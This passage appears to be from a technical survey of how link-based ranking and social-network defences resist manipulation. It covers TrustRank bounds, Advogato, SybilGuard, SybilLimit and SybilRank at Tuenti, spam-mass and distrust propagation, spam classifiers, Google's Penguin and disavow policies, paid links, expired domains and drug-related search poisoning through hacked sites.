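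Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, proved a limit on the total score of bad pages that holds however many fake pages an attacker creates. An honest page is called confused if it links to a bad one, and $p$ is the chance that the surfer stops at any given page, which is $1-\beta$. If no seed is bad, all bad pages together score at most $1/p - 1$ times what the confused pages scored before the attack, or 5.67 times at the usual $p$ of 0.15. To end on a bad page, a surfer starting from a seed must first reach a confused page and then continue, which has a probability of at most $1-p$ times the chance of reaching a confused page. Before the attack, the chance of stopping on a confused page was at least $p$ times the chance of reaching one. Dividing the first bound by the second gives the limit.

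A larger $p$ lowers the limit. At $p$ = 0.5, the bad pages could score no more than the confused pages had. But Levien (2004) points out in a draft doctoral thesis, *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, that when walks are too short, they also miss many of the good pages.

The manipulator still has to obtain attack edges. Ruderman expects the money or effort needed to get one from a page to be roughly proportional to the page's score, since busy sites guard themselves better and charge more for links. That is plausible where an editor sells the link, but on a popular message board without moderators, getting the same link takes only the time needed to write a post.

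### Advogato and limits on the number of fakes

TrustRank limits how much score fakes can get. Levien designed a method to limit how many fakes can get into a group, and used it on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as competent developers, and only those the method accepted could post articles.

The method treats trust as a quantity that flows from a seed. Each member has a capacity that depends on distance from the seed: 800 for the seed, 200 one or two steps away, 50 at three steps, and less beyond that. An accepted member uses up one unit and can pass on the rest through certifications. A program finds the flow that accepts the most members. If a member with capacity $c$ certifies a fake, at most $c-1$ units can reach fakes through that member, and every accepted fake uses up one. The number of accepted fakes therefore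 cannot exceed the sum of $c-1$ over all fooled members. Ten fooled members three steps from the seed could let in at most 490 fakes, however many the manipulator created.

The limit exists because the method evaluates all accounts together, and they compete for the same supply. Levien showed that judging each account separately cannot work as well. If such a method accepts an honest account because of $n$ endorsements, a manipulator who controls those $n$ endorsers can have them endorse a fake account in the same way, and the method must accept it too. The manipulator can repeat this for any number of fakes.

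Ruderman found a weakness in the guarantee. Capacity depends only on distance from the seed, and an attack can shorten distances. In Ruderman's example, the manipulator fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 remote members with a capacity of 1 each. Adding up the capacities, minus one for each member, suggests a limit of 399 fakes. But if the first member certifies a fake account and that account certifies the 400 remote members, they move close to the seed. Each now has a capacity of 25, and up to 9,999 fakes can get in. Matt Brubeck, a reader of *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a blog post on the same attack, replied that the objection depends on how one interprets the attack model. The theorem holds if one counts capacities after the attack, since 400 × 24 + 399 is 9,999, but it is then no longer useful for predicting how much damage an attack will do.

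Levien reported an extremely low level of spam and trolling on the site, which by then had more than 1,000 active members, but described this evidence as anecdotal. Members did, however, certify a fake account called "rms", the initials by which developers know Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. Ruderman counted 288 members who had certified it at the highest level, which put it in fourth place on the site. One of them had been fairly sure it was fake and certified it anyway, as a tribute to Stallman. The manipulator got large numbers of honest people to endorse a bad source just by choosing a name.

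### Bounds per attack edge

Social networks offer a different kind of endorsement, friendship, which both people have to accept. Someone with a million fake accounts can freely connect them to each other, but has to persuade a real person to accept each link between a fake account and a real one, called an attack edge. If there are few attack edges, they form a bottleneck between the fake and real accounts.

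*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) used this to let members of a network decide for themselves whom to accept. Each member has a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. Routes that arrive by the same link therefore leave by the same outgoing link, so two routes that cross a link in the same direction stay together from then on. One member accepts another if their routes meet and the second member has registered at the meeting point. Two honest routes will almost certainly meet if they are long enough, for the same reason that two people in a modest crowd often share a birthday. Routes from fakes must enter over an attack edge, and those that enter over the same edge follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each can register only one identity, so the number of fakes per attack edge cannot exceed the length of a route.

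In a network of a million members, that limit was still nearly 2,000 fakes per attack edge. *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) replaced the long route with many short ones, compared their ends, and lowered the limit to about 10. To outnumber the honest members, a manipulator would need real relationships with nearly 100,000 of them, compared with 500 against SybilGuard. Any method that works this way must accept at least some constant number of fakes per attack edge, so little further improvement is possible.

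Both are meant for networks that no one runs. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presented SybilRank for a company that can see its whole network. SybilRank starts by giving trust to the seeds, and at each step every account divides all its trust equally among its friends. After enough steps, every account, including the fakes, would hold trust in proportion to its number of friends. To prevent this, SybilRank stops after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the network's size. By then trust has spread evenly among the honest accounts, and only some of it has leaked over the attack edges. Dividing each account's trust by its number of friends gives a ranking with most of the fakes at the bottom.

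| Method | Most fakes accepted | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Advogato | $c-1$ per fooled member with capacity $c$ | Capacities as they stand after the attack |
| SybilGuard | Of order $\sqrt{n}\log n$ per attack edge; about 2,000 for a million members | Fewer than about 15,000 attack edges |
| SybilLimit | Of order $\log n$ per attack edge; about 10 for a million members | Fewer than about 100,000 attack edges |
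| SybilRank | Of order $\log n$ per attack edge (fakes ranked above honest accounts) | The manipulator places attack edges at random |

Here $n$ is the number of honest members for SybilGuard and SybilLimit, and the size of the whole network for SybilRank. *Brief Announcement*, by Tran, Li and colleagues, lowered the bound further, to order $\log k$ fakes per attack edge, where $k$ is the number of attack edges. Cao and colleagues found that this method did worse than SybilLimit and SybilRank in simulations, because it relies on a regularity that real networks often lack.

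The main difference between SybilRank and TrustRank is that in SybilRank, trust never jumps back to the seeds. In simulations, Cao and colleagues compared SybilRank with EigenTrust, which uses TrustRank's mechanism in peer-to-peer networks. In most attacks, EigenTrust's rates of false alarms and missed fakes were at least 20 percent higher. EigenTrust's repeated jumps concentrate trust near the seeds. In one test with 10,000 honest accounts, more than 9,400 received so little trust that they could not be told from fakes. This fits the AltaVista result, where TrustRank was excellent near the top but helped little lower down.

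None of the three bounds for social networks applies directly to the web, because they all assume that both sides agreed to each link. On the web, anyone can link to a botanical garden's website without asking.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on an August 2011 snapshot of Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, with 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. Fourteen Tuenti employees worked full-time reviewing accounts that users had reported, and only about 5 percent of those accounts were fake.

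The researchers inspected 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking, and all were fake. They then checked random samples further up. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000. Above that, the share dropped abruptly to about 50 percent and then to about 10 percent. By reviewing the lowest 200,000 accounts, staff could find 180,000 fakes in about 570 hours, compared with about 10,300 hours under the old procedure.

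The fakes higher in the ranking had made friends with many real users, which the method can't handle. Tuenti kept the number of these fakes confidential, so the experiment shows how reliably accounts flagged by SybilRank turn out to be fake, but not what proportion of all fakes it catches. The conditions were also favourable, because people could join Tuenti only by invitation and the researchers had removed the friendships of accounts with extremely many friends before they started.

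One way to deal with easy attack edges is to give some of them less weight. *Integro* describes a system that predicts from users' behaviour who is likely to be fooled by a fake account and reduces the weight of their links. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a later trial at Tuenti, the system achieved up to ten times the precision of SybilRank. The same idea would suit the web, where a link from an unmoderated forum deserves less weight than one from an edited page.

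### Large topics get more trust

A seed set always covers some subjects better than others. *Topical TrustRank*, by Wu, Goel and Davison, showed that a page's TrustRank score is a weighted average of the scores it would get from each topic's seeds alone, with each topic weighted by its number of seeds. If 900 of 1,000 seeds are about sport and 100 are about gardening, sport counts nine times as much. Spammers who trick someone in the sports community into linking to their page can then get it ranked above a legitimate page about gardening. In a crawl of 65 million pages, the topics with the most seeds dominated the 50 highest scores.

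Their remedy is to calculate a separate score for each topic and add the scores up with equal weight. They tested it on about 350,000 Swiss sites, 3,589 of which a search company had labelled as spam. The seeds were 20,005 sites from a web directory with 20 topics. The measure was how many of the labelled spam sites remained in the top ten of 20 buckets:

| Method | Spam sites in the top ten buckets |
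|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 |
| TrustRank | 58 |
| Seeds divided at random into 20 groups, average of ten trials | 55 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 |
| Topical TrustRank with several refinements | 33 |

With random groups as a control, the best of the ten trials left 46 spam sites, so dividing by topic helps more than dividing at random. The last row has 43 percent fewer spam sites than TrustRank, but the researchers chose its refinements by trying them on the same labelled sites, so the gain would probably be smaller on a fresh set.

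Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights also raise the ranking of spam in small communities. In the example with 1,000 seeds, each gardening seed now carries nine times as much trust as each sports seed, so a spammer gains more than before by fooling a gardening site.

### Communities that look like fakes

The guarantees for social networks assume that the honest part of the network is well connected, or "fast mixing". This means that after a few random steps, a walker there could be almost anywhere, almost regardless of where it started. If only a few links connect two honest groups, trust that starts in one spreads to the other as poorly as it spreads to the fakes.

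*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) tested SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes on an artificial network of honest members, split into two communities of 256 with only a few links between them. The schemes ordered members within each community differently, but all four ranked the trusted member's own community above the other. The researchers concluded that such schemes work by finding the community around a trusted member, and that off-the-shelf community-detection software could do the same job. *SoK*, a survey of these defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, connects them to community detection through the theory of random walks. An honest outsider therefore looks like a fake to these schemes, and a manipulator can gain a lot from a few well-placed links inside the right community.

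Measurements disagree on how well connected real networks are. The SybilLimit paper by Yu and colleagues found that walks of 10 to 20 steps mixed well in three real networks of up to nearly a million members. *Keep your friends close* reports that walks have to be much longer in networks with strong ties, such as those between co-authors, than in online social networks, because strong ties come in tight communities. The approach therefore offers weaker guarantees in networks whose links are harder to fake.

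Cao and colleagues reply that SybilRank only needs trust to spread faster among honest accounts than from them to the fakes, and that seeds in every community make up for its slow spread between communities. At Tuenti, software found 25 communities of more than 100,000 accounts each, and the researchers checked four accounts in every community before placing any trust there. They also found that, in the large communities, walks from random accounts mostly needed fewer than 100 steps to mix, while walks from fakes needed far more. But SybilRank had already caught these fakes, so they were bound to be poorly connected.

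Spreading the seeds answers the objection for communities large enough to be noticed. For smaller ones, it may be better not to label anyone as fake. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues distinguish schemes that detect fakes from schemes that tolerate them but limit what they can gain, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*. Honest outsiders lose less under the second kind.

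### New and obscure sources

Plain PageRank gives a fixed minimum score even to a page that nobody links to, while TrustRank gives nothing to such a page or to any other that can't be reached from a seed by following links. More than 13 million of AltaVista's 31 million sites had no incoming links. Gyöngyi and colleagues reply that this does little harm, because such sites rank at the bottom anyway and hardly anyone sees them. That is a fair reply for a search engine that needs ten good results, but it doesn't help the owner of an honest new site.

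Using more seeds doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues used 194,000 seed pages on their crawl of 65 million pages, and about 80 percent of the crawl still received no trust. In a random sample of 148 pages that had dropped to a lower bucket under TrustRank than under PageRank, only 30 were spam. The other four-fifths had dropped because they were far from the seeds, and with topical scores the share was still about 70 percent. Requiring seeds to belong to an institution probably makes this worse for independent experts, who depend on links from an institution or its neighbours.

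At Tuenti, SybilRank's designers put off judging very recent accounts, since a real newcomer with three friends looks much like a fake. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents a Facebook algorithm that judges new accounts after only a few friend requests. It relies partly on how recipients respond, since people respond differently to fakes and to real users. Given one fake and one real newcomer, it picks out the fake more than 90 percent of the time. The web has no equivalent, because a link shows that somebody endorsed a page, but there is no record of the people who saw the page and decided not to link to it.

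### The seed list as a target

TrustRank makes farms worthless, but it also makes seeds extremely valuable. With 178 seeds, whoever controls one of them can keep at least 1/178 of all the trust on the web. In a web of 31 million sites, that equals the total PageRank of a farm with 174,000 sites.

Cao and colleagues divide trust among many seeds, so one bad choice wastes only a small part of it. Because SybilRank can start from almost any honest account, the operator can also choose seeds that a manipulator is unlikely to guess. When the researchers simulated a manipulator who knew the seeds and placed 200 attack edges as close as possible to one of them, every method they tested performed worse. SybilRank held up best because it gives no special bonus to a seed's neighbours.

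TrustRank's seeds are easier to predict, because they have to be pages from which much of the web can be reached, and anyone with a copy of the link graph can work out which pages those are. Spammers had already filled the top of AltaVista's candidate list with copies of the Open Directory that they had made for other purposes, and only the later checks kept those copies out of the seed set.

Those checks are feasible for 1,250 sites but not for 20,005. Wu and colleagues took their Swiss seeds from the directory without filtering them, and the seeds included 95 of the labelled spam sites. Discarding the half of each topic's seeds with the lowest trust scores left 42 spam sites in the top ten buckets, the same number as before. Even a list that was clean at first can later include spam, because a spammer can register a listed site's expired domain name and take over its place in the seed set.

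## Detecting manipulation and taking authority away

A seed set keeps most spam away from the top of a ranking, but spammers still get links from honest sites and sometimes get onto the seed list. A search engine therefore also has to find pages with unearned authority and remove that authority. The fifth assumption, that a system can correct its errors once it finds them, depends on how well this works.

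### Spam mass

A page is suspicious when it has a high PageRank and almost none of it comes from trusted sources. A high PageRank alone is not suspicious, and neither is a low trust score, since most obscure honest sites have little trust. Gyöngyi, Berkhin and colleagues (2006) turned this observation into a measure in *Link Spam Detection Based on Mass Estimation*.

PageRank only passes along the fixed amounts that all pages receive, so a page's score is the sum of a part that started on good pages and a part that started on spam pages. The part that started on spam pages is the page's spam mass.

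Nobody knows which of the web's pages are good, so a search engine has to estimate the split. It chooses a large core of trusted hosts and calculates a second score $t(p)$, in which only the core receives the fixed amount, as in TrustRank. The core's amounts are scaled up to match what all good pages together would receive. If $r(p)$ is the page's ordinary PageRank, the estimated share of spam mass is

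$$m(p) = \frac{r(p)-t(p)}{r(p)} = 1-\frac{t(p)}{r(p)}$$

A value near 1 means that trusted sources account for almost none of the score.

An example web has seven pages. The botanical garden's page *G* links to the warning *P* and, because the garden was tricked, also to *E*, the page that calls the berries edible. *P* links back to *G*. The owner of *E* has four farm pages, which exchange links with *E*. In the table, the average page scores 1, the damping factor is 0.85, and the core contains only *G*.

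| Page | PageRank | True share from spam pages | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* (garden) | 0.43 | 0% | −8% |
| *P* (poisonous) | 0.33 | 0% | 40% |
| *E* (edible) | 3.04 | 78% | 76% |

The estimate is close for *E* but badly wrong for *P*, because *P* is a good page outside the core and the calculation attributes any score that doesn't come from the core to spam. A search engine can limit such errors by flagging only pages with both a high PageRank and an estimated spam share close to 1.

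Gyöngyi, Berkhin and colleagues applied this rule to Yahoo!'s graph of more than 73 million hosts, with a core of about half a million directory, government and educational hosts. The rule identified tens of thousands of heavily boosted spam hosts. Most of its mistakes were in groups of hosts that the core hardly covered, such as the Chinese trading site Alibaba and a community of Brazilian blogs. Adding a few of Alibaba's main hosts to the core sharply lowered the estimates for its other hosts. Castillo and Davison therefore advise including many diverse good sites in the core, not only the best ones.

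A small core makes the measure much less reliable. In *Know your Neighbors*, Castillo, Donato and colleagues (2006) used 3,800 seeds drawn at random from the Open Directory. They found that the ratio of TrustRank to PageRank separated spam from normal hosts very well, but used alone it wrongly flagged about 25 percent of the normal hosts. Normal hosts outnumbered spam hosts by at least four to one in their data, so the number of normal hosts wrongly flagged was at least as large as the total number of spam hosts.

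### Spreading distrust backwards

Spam mass starts from known good sites. A search engine also has a growing list of known bad ones, and it can use links to find their associates. Search optimizers know the method as BadRank, and researchers also call it Anti-TrustRank. Its rationale, as Castillo and Davison explain it, is that page owners can't control who links to them but can control what they link to, so linking to spam counts as taking part in it. Distrust therefore travels against the direction of the links:

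$$b(p) = \alpha \sum_{p \to q} \frac{b(q)}{i(q)} + (1-\alpha)\,s(p)$$

Here $b(p)$ is the distrust score of page $p$, the sum runs over the pages that $p$ links to, and $i(q)$ is the number of links leading to $q$. If $p$ is a known spam page, $s(p)$ is 1 divided by the number of known spam pages. Otherwise it is 0. Known spam pages with a high PageRank make good starting points, because many other pages lead to them in a few steps.

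Real link patterns support the idea. Castillo and colleagues found that almost all normal hosts linked mostly to other normal hosts. For more than 85 percent of spam hosts, over 70 percent of the labelled hosts linking to them were also spam. For more than three-quarters of normal hosts, less than 20 percent of the labelled hosts linking to them were spam.

Spam hosts, however, linked to both kinds. This is one reason distrust is not simply negative trust. If distrust flowed forwards as trust does, a spammer could discredit the botanical garden by linking to it.

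Sending distrust backwards can also penalize legitimate pages, as the seven-page web shows. With *E* as the only known spam page, the distrust scores are 0.36 for *E*, 0.22 for the garden page *G*, 0.19 for the warning page *P* and only 0.06 for each farm page. The garden linked to spam once, yet its score is more than three times that of a page built for spamming. The warning never linked to spam. Both score badly because they link to each other, so the distrust that reaches the garden circulates between them.

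If distrust stopped after one step, *P* would receive none and *G* would receive as much as a farm page. In experiments that Castillo and Davison cite, a good method let trust travel many steps but distrust only one. People readily accept a friend of a friend, but an enemy's enemy is not reliably someone to trust. Another method they describe adds a page to the spam set only when there is enough evidence against it, which would protect a site with a single bad link.

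A score of zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that nobody has judged a page or that the page has a neutral reputation. Ordinary links don't show whether an author disapproves of the page they point to. A proposal called VoteLinks would have let authors mark a link as a vote for or against a page, but only a simpler label, "nofollow", came into real use, and it just tells search engines to treat the link as neutral.

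*A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues) describes how hard it is to find a model of distrust that is both logically consistent and psychologically plausible. *Propagating Both Trust and Distrust with Target Differentiation for Combating Web Spam* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) notes that combining good and bad seeds can improve results, but criticises existing algorithms for spreading both kinds of score regardless of which page receives them. In the berry web, the garden's high trust would be a reason to discount most of the distrust from *E*.

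### Classifiers and labelled neighbours

A classifier can weigh many weak clues at once. People label a sample of hosts as spam or normal, and a program learns which combinations of measurable features distinguish the two.

Some features used to detect spam come from the text of the pages. Spam pages are often machine-made, and Spirin and Han report a study that detected the most volatile spam hosts with 97.2 percent accuracy using only how fast a host's pages changed from week to week. A classifier that combined many content features caught 86.2 percent of spam pages and correctly passed 97.8 percent of non-spam pages.

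Other features describe the links around a page. A link farm has many pages close to its target but few further out. Truncated PageRank discards the score that reaches a page over the first few links, so a farm's target loses much of its score. Another feature compares how many pages can reach a given page in one step, two steps and so on. Castillo and colleagues found that for most normal hosts this number grew at least 2.2-fold with each of the first few steps, whereas for many spam hosts the slowest growth was only 1.3- to 1.7-fold.

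In *Web Spam Detection*, Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues tested link features on a 2002 crawl of 18.5 million pages in the .uk domain. One of the researchers spent about three working days classifying more than 5,000 hosts. Simple counts of incoming and outgoing links caught 73 to 74 percent of the spam hosts, and all link features together caught 80 to 81 percent. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1 to 3 percent of normal hosts.

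Because a single person's labels are a weak basis for comparing methods, the researchers then organised a public collection, WEBSPAM-UK2006. It holds 77.9 million pages from about 11,400 hosts, and volunteers labelled the hosts in pairs. In their 6,552 evaluations, the volunteers chose "spam" 22 percent of the time and "borderline" 11 percent of the time, and they could not decide in another 5 percent. The task was difficult. In one shopping network, for example, they labelled six subdomains as spam and two very similar ones as normal. A second collection followed in 2007.

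On this collection, Castillo and colleagues trained decision trees with 140 link features and 96 content features for each host. They used the trees to predict how likely each host was to be spam. For each host, they then averaged the predictions for all hosts that linked to it or received links from it, added this average as a new feature, and trained the classifier again. Because the average uses predictions, people don't need to have checked the neighbouring hosts.

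| Information used | Spam hosts detected | Normal hosts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 64.9% | 3.7% |
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% |
| Content and links | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Content, links and neighbours | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| The same, with a second round of neighbours | 88.4% | 6.3% |

The last two rows show the main improvement. Using neighbours' labels cut the share of spam missed from 21.3 to 11.6 percent, with slightly more false alarms, and the new feature became the most informative one in the tree. Grouping hosts into clusters and spreading the predictions by random walk, which also use the neighbours, added very little to the combined classifier.

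The classifier still raises too many false alarms for automatic removal. About a third of the hosts it flagged were normal, judging by the overall accuracy that Castillo and colleagues report. A search engine can make the classifier more cautious, but the classifier then misses more spam. For borderline cases, Castillo and Davison recommend reducing the weight of suspicious links instead of demoting the page, so that searchers can still find it.

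### When spammers change tactics

A classifier learns from spam that people have already recognised. Gan and Suel observe in *Improving Web Spam Classifiers Using Link Structure* that spammers respond to every new defence with new techniques, but they think engineers can adapt classifiers quickly by retraining them.

Results on the WEBSPAM collection give some idea of how far the accuracy of spam detection can drop from one data set to another. Castillo and colleagues used essentially the same content features and training technique as one earlier study, and the same link features as another. They scored below 0.7 on the usual combined measure of accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.88 in both earlier studies. Average word length had separated spam from normal pages very well in the older content data, but its distribution was almost identical for the two groups in the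 new data.

Not all of this can be attributed to spammers' learning, because the data also differed. The new collection came from a different crawl, and many volunteers had labelled it. The older link data came from a sample weighted towards hosts with a high PageRank. But the result shows that a detection rate measured on one collection is a poor guide to the rate on the next.

Some clues are harder to fake than others. Becchetti, Castillo and colleagues point out in *Link Analysis for Web Spam Detection* (2007) that a spammer can easily copy a whole honest website and change a few links, which may defeat every test of the text. Rebuilding a link farm across several domains is harder. This is a reason to use link features, although Spirin and Han cite a later study in which better learning methods did so well with easily computed content features that PageRank and similar measures added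 almost nothing.

Detection doesn't have to be perfect to discourage spammers. If it catches 88.4 percent of spam hosts before they earn anything, a spammer has to build between eight and nine hosts, on average, for each one that survives. That is still profitable when a host costs a few dollars and a surviving one earns hundreds, but the same detection rate can stop spam that earns less relative to its cost.

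### Penalties as a weapon

Incoming links from spam hosts are among the best signs that a host is spam, but anyone can create them. Suppose the garden page and the warning page link only to each other, and each has the average PageRank of 1. A rival then links to the warning page from four farm pages. The warning page's PageRank rises to 2.84, of which 65 percent is spam mass. The garden page's PageRank becomes 61 percent spam mass, although nobody connected with either page has done anything wrong.

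The result depends on the search engine's policy. If it counts the links, the rival has helped the warning. If it penalises pages with a large spam mass, the rival has removed a competitor using only four pages. If it ignores the links, nothing changes. Ignoring them is the only policy that rewards neither spam nor sabotage, but a spammer who gets caught loses only the value of the links and can try again, whereas under a penalty they could lose the whole site.

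Google at first relied heavily on penalties. In April 2012 it launched an update called Penguin, which demoted sites that it judged to have broken its rules, including its rules on links. Its staff also penalized sites by hand for "unnatural links". Site owners who had bought links, or whose predecessors had, now needed to get rid of them, but many of the links were on sites whose owners would not cooperate. Some site owners also feared sabotage, which the search trade calls negative SEO.

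In October 2012, Google introduced a tool that let site owners list incoming links they wanted the company to ignore. *A new tool to disavow links*, the company's announcement, described the tool's main purpose as helping owners clean up after bad search optimizers or their own mistakes. Google said that it worked hard to prevent outsiders from harming a site's ranking, but that owners who were still worried could use the tool. This statement does not rule out sabotage or show how often it succeeded. An owner whose ranking drops also has an obvious reason to blame a rival.

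Google later moved towards ignoring bad links. In *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016), it announced that Penguin would devalue spam instead of affecting the ranking of a whole site. In December 2022 it said that its spam-detection system, SpamBrain, would neutralise unnatural links, and that any credit they had passed on would be lost. Google's help pages now say that most sites don't need the disavow tool because Google can usually work out which links to trust. Google still imposes some penalties by hand, so the change reduced the opportunity for sabotage but did not remove it.

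### A year of product reviews

For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) measured how well search engines were resisting manipulation in product reviews. They followed the results of 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year, ending in 2023. Many review sites use affiliate marketing, in which they earn a commission when a reader follows a link to a shop and buys something. This gives them a reason to produce large numbers of pages that rank well, whether or not anyone has tested the product.

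Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, but most of the reviews in the search results did. To check whether this reflected what was available, the researchers ran the queries through a simple search system on ClueWeb22, a large research crawl, and found less affiliate content there. Pages with more affiliate links also tended to have simpler text. Large affiliate spam campaigns worked on all three search engines. Ranking changes noticeably reduced the spam, but usually only temporarily.

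Google's results improved somewhat over the year and contained less of this spam than its competitors', but the quality of the text declined on all three engines. Google replied that the study looked only at product reviews and did not reflect the overall quality of its search. The objection is reasonable, since few other subjects offer a commission on almost every click. Affiliate links aren't proof of spam either, and the researchers found the boundary between useful reviews and mass-produced pages increasingly blurred.

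In March 2024 Google changed its ranking systems again and introduced new spam policies, including rules on expired domains and hosted content. It later reported that searchers were seeing 45 percent less low-quality, unoriginal content. Google published too little about its method for anyone to compare this figure with the measurements of Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues.

### Why corrections take effect

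Search engines can keep countering manipulation because they repeatedly recalculate authority scores. In the seven-page web, *E* scores 3.04 with the help of its farm. If the search engine identifies the four farm pages and leaves their links out of the next calculation, *E* drops to 0.33, the same score as the warning. Nobody needs to trace where the farm's influence went, because the new scores don't include it. Most of the remaining 0.33 comes from the garden's mistaken link, which the engine can remove in the same way.

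The effect on searchers is almost as direct. A demoted page loses its place as soon as the new ranking is in use, and the page below it moves up. The old order can still have some influence, because searchers click mostly on the top results and, as Spirin and Han note, search engines also use click records to tune their rankings. But removing a host from the index takes it out of the results for every query, including those nobody checked.

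Corrections take effect only after a recalculation, though. Until September 2016, Google updated the list of sites affected by Penguin separately from the rest of its index, and the last such update was in October 2014. Owners who had removed their bad links since then could wait almost two years to recover, as could owners of sites that Penguin had demoted by mistake. In September 2016, Google began refreshing the data continuously, and changes usually took effect soon after it recrawled a page.

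## Authority that is bought, inherited or borrowed

The detection methods described so far look for authority that comes from suspicious places. If a spammer pays a university department to link to a page, the page's estimated share of spam mass falls, because the link really is on a trusted site. A manipulator can get the same advantage by registering a defunct charity's old web address, breaking into a newspaper's server, or renting a section of the newspaper's site.

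### Paid links and private networks

A scoring formula cannot distinguish a paid link from any other. If the botanical garden in the berry web had sold its link to *E*, the page that calls the berries edible, it would have earned a fee and lost nothing in the ranking, because only the warning page's score fell. Paid links therefore break the assumption that trusted sources seldom endorse bad ones. They also weaken the assumption that endorsements are hard to obtain, since anyone with enough money can buy one.

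Google forbids exchanging money, goods or services for links meant to affect rankings, including sending a free product in return for a review with a link. It accepts paid links as a normal part of advertising if the seller adds a label such as "nofollow". The rule depends on sellers to disclose the deal, but a buyer who wants authority is paying for a link without the label.

The best-known case is J.C. Penney, an American department-store chain. In February 2011, David Segal reported in the New York Times that the store had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A search specialist whom Segal consulted found 2,015 pages linking to the store's dresses page, many of them on sites unrelated to clothing. The company said it had not authorised the links, and it dismissed its search consultants. Google demoted the store by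 hand, and in about two hours one evening it fell from first place to 71st in a search for Samsonite luggage.

J.C. Penney did sell dresses, so a searcher who clicked on the top result was not badly served, and nothing on the store's own pages would have revealed the scheme. Castillo and Davison note that people who label spam have to decide whether to mark the page that contains a bad link, the page that benefits from it, or the link alone. In this case, Google penalised J.C. Penney, which had benefited from the links.

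A private site network is a group of sites that one party runs as if they were independent, to link to its own pages or those of paying customers. It resembles a link farm, except that its sites have authority of their own. Under PageRank, a new farm page can pass on only 0.13 times the average page's score. Suppose a network has 20 sites, each with a page that scores 1,000 times the average and links only to the target. Together they pass on 17,000 times the average score, as much as 133,000 new farm pages would. A seed set does not protect against such a network if the sites' own links come from trusted places. Google's rules cover these networks by forbidding low-value content created mainly to manipulate links.

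### Expired domains

Owners lease domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. Links on other sites still point to it, because the people who made them have little reason to check them again. If nobody else wants the name, the new owner pays a registration fee of a few dollars and gets endorsements that may have taken the old owner years to earn.

In the berry web, suppose the owner of the warning page *P* lets its domain lapse, and the owner of *E* registers it and uses the old address to claim that the berries are edible. No link has changed, so PageRank, TrustRank and harmonic centrality all give the page the same score that the warning had. The garden's link now counts as an endorsement of a claim that its staff never saw. An expired domain therefore lets a manipulator break the assumption about cost without deceiving or paying anyone whose links count.

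Google introduced a rule against expired domain abuse in March 2024. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines the practice as buying an expired domain and using it mainly to manipulate rankings, with content of little or no value to users. Its example is a former medical site that now hosts low-quality casino content. The current rules add the examples of affiliate content on a former government agency site, commercial medical products on a former medical charity site, and casino pages on a former elementary school site.

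Google also says that using an old domain name for a new, original site is fine if the site is meant to serve people first. The rule therefore turns on purpose, which a search engine has to infer from how the content changed. An abrupt switch from school news to casinos is easy to spot, but a gardening site that continues under a new owner as a slightly worse gardening site is not. Google's announcement gives no figure for how often spammers reuse domains, so it is impossible to tell from it how much of the problem the rule has removed. (People who build training sets face a related risk, since a page can change hands between the day somebody lists its address and the day somebody downloads it.)

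### Hacked sites

A manipulator who breaks into a site can use its authority while its owner still runs it. Researchers have measured this method far better than the others, mainly because sellers of prescription drugs used it on a huge scale.

Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, describe how such an attack works. The attackers break into a site that ranks well and make it appear in the results for drug queries. The site redirects anyone who clicks on the result to an intermediary, called a traffic broker, which sends them on to an unlicensed pharmacy. The site's administrators may notice nothing, because the redirect can be set to work only for people who arrive from a search for drugs. In one example, a search for a painkiller without a prescription led to a university's parking services website.

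From April 2010 to September 2013, the researchers collected Google's results for 218 drug-related queries. Because the way they could collect results changed along the way, they sampled the earlier data to match the later data, which left 1.6 million results from November 2010 onwards:

| Kind of result | Share of results |
|---|---|
| Hacked site that redirects visitors | 38.8% |
| Site that redirected earlier or began to do so later | 5.9% |
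| Hacked site with drug content but no redirect | 4.7% |
| Unlicensed pharmacy | 16.9% |
| Spam post on a blog or forum | 7.1% |
| Health information | 7.7% |
| Licensed pharmacy | 0.2% |
| Unclassified | 18.8% |

About half of the results were on sites that attackers had broken into, and licensed pharmacies hardly appeared. The share of sites that actively redirected visitors grew from around 30 percent in late 2010 to nearly 60 percent in late 2012. Among the top ten results, redirects were somewhat less common, but direct links to unlicensed pharmacies were more common.

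Searchers got these results even when they were not looking for illegal sellers. The researchers classed only 26 of the 218 queries as showing illicit intent. Another 75 were harmless questions, such as one about the side effects of Prozac, and 117 fell in between. Redirecting sites were the largest group of results for all three kinds.

These figures describe one trade on one search engine, and the researchers chose that trade because it was known for abuse. The figures don't show how much of the attackers' success came from the hacked hosts' standing, because hacked sites also linked to each other, as sites in a link farm do. But the problem went beyond drugs. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) studied attacks that spread malicious software through popular search topics, and found at least one malicious link among the top results in 36 percent of the searches sampled on Google and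 Bing.

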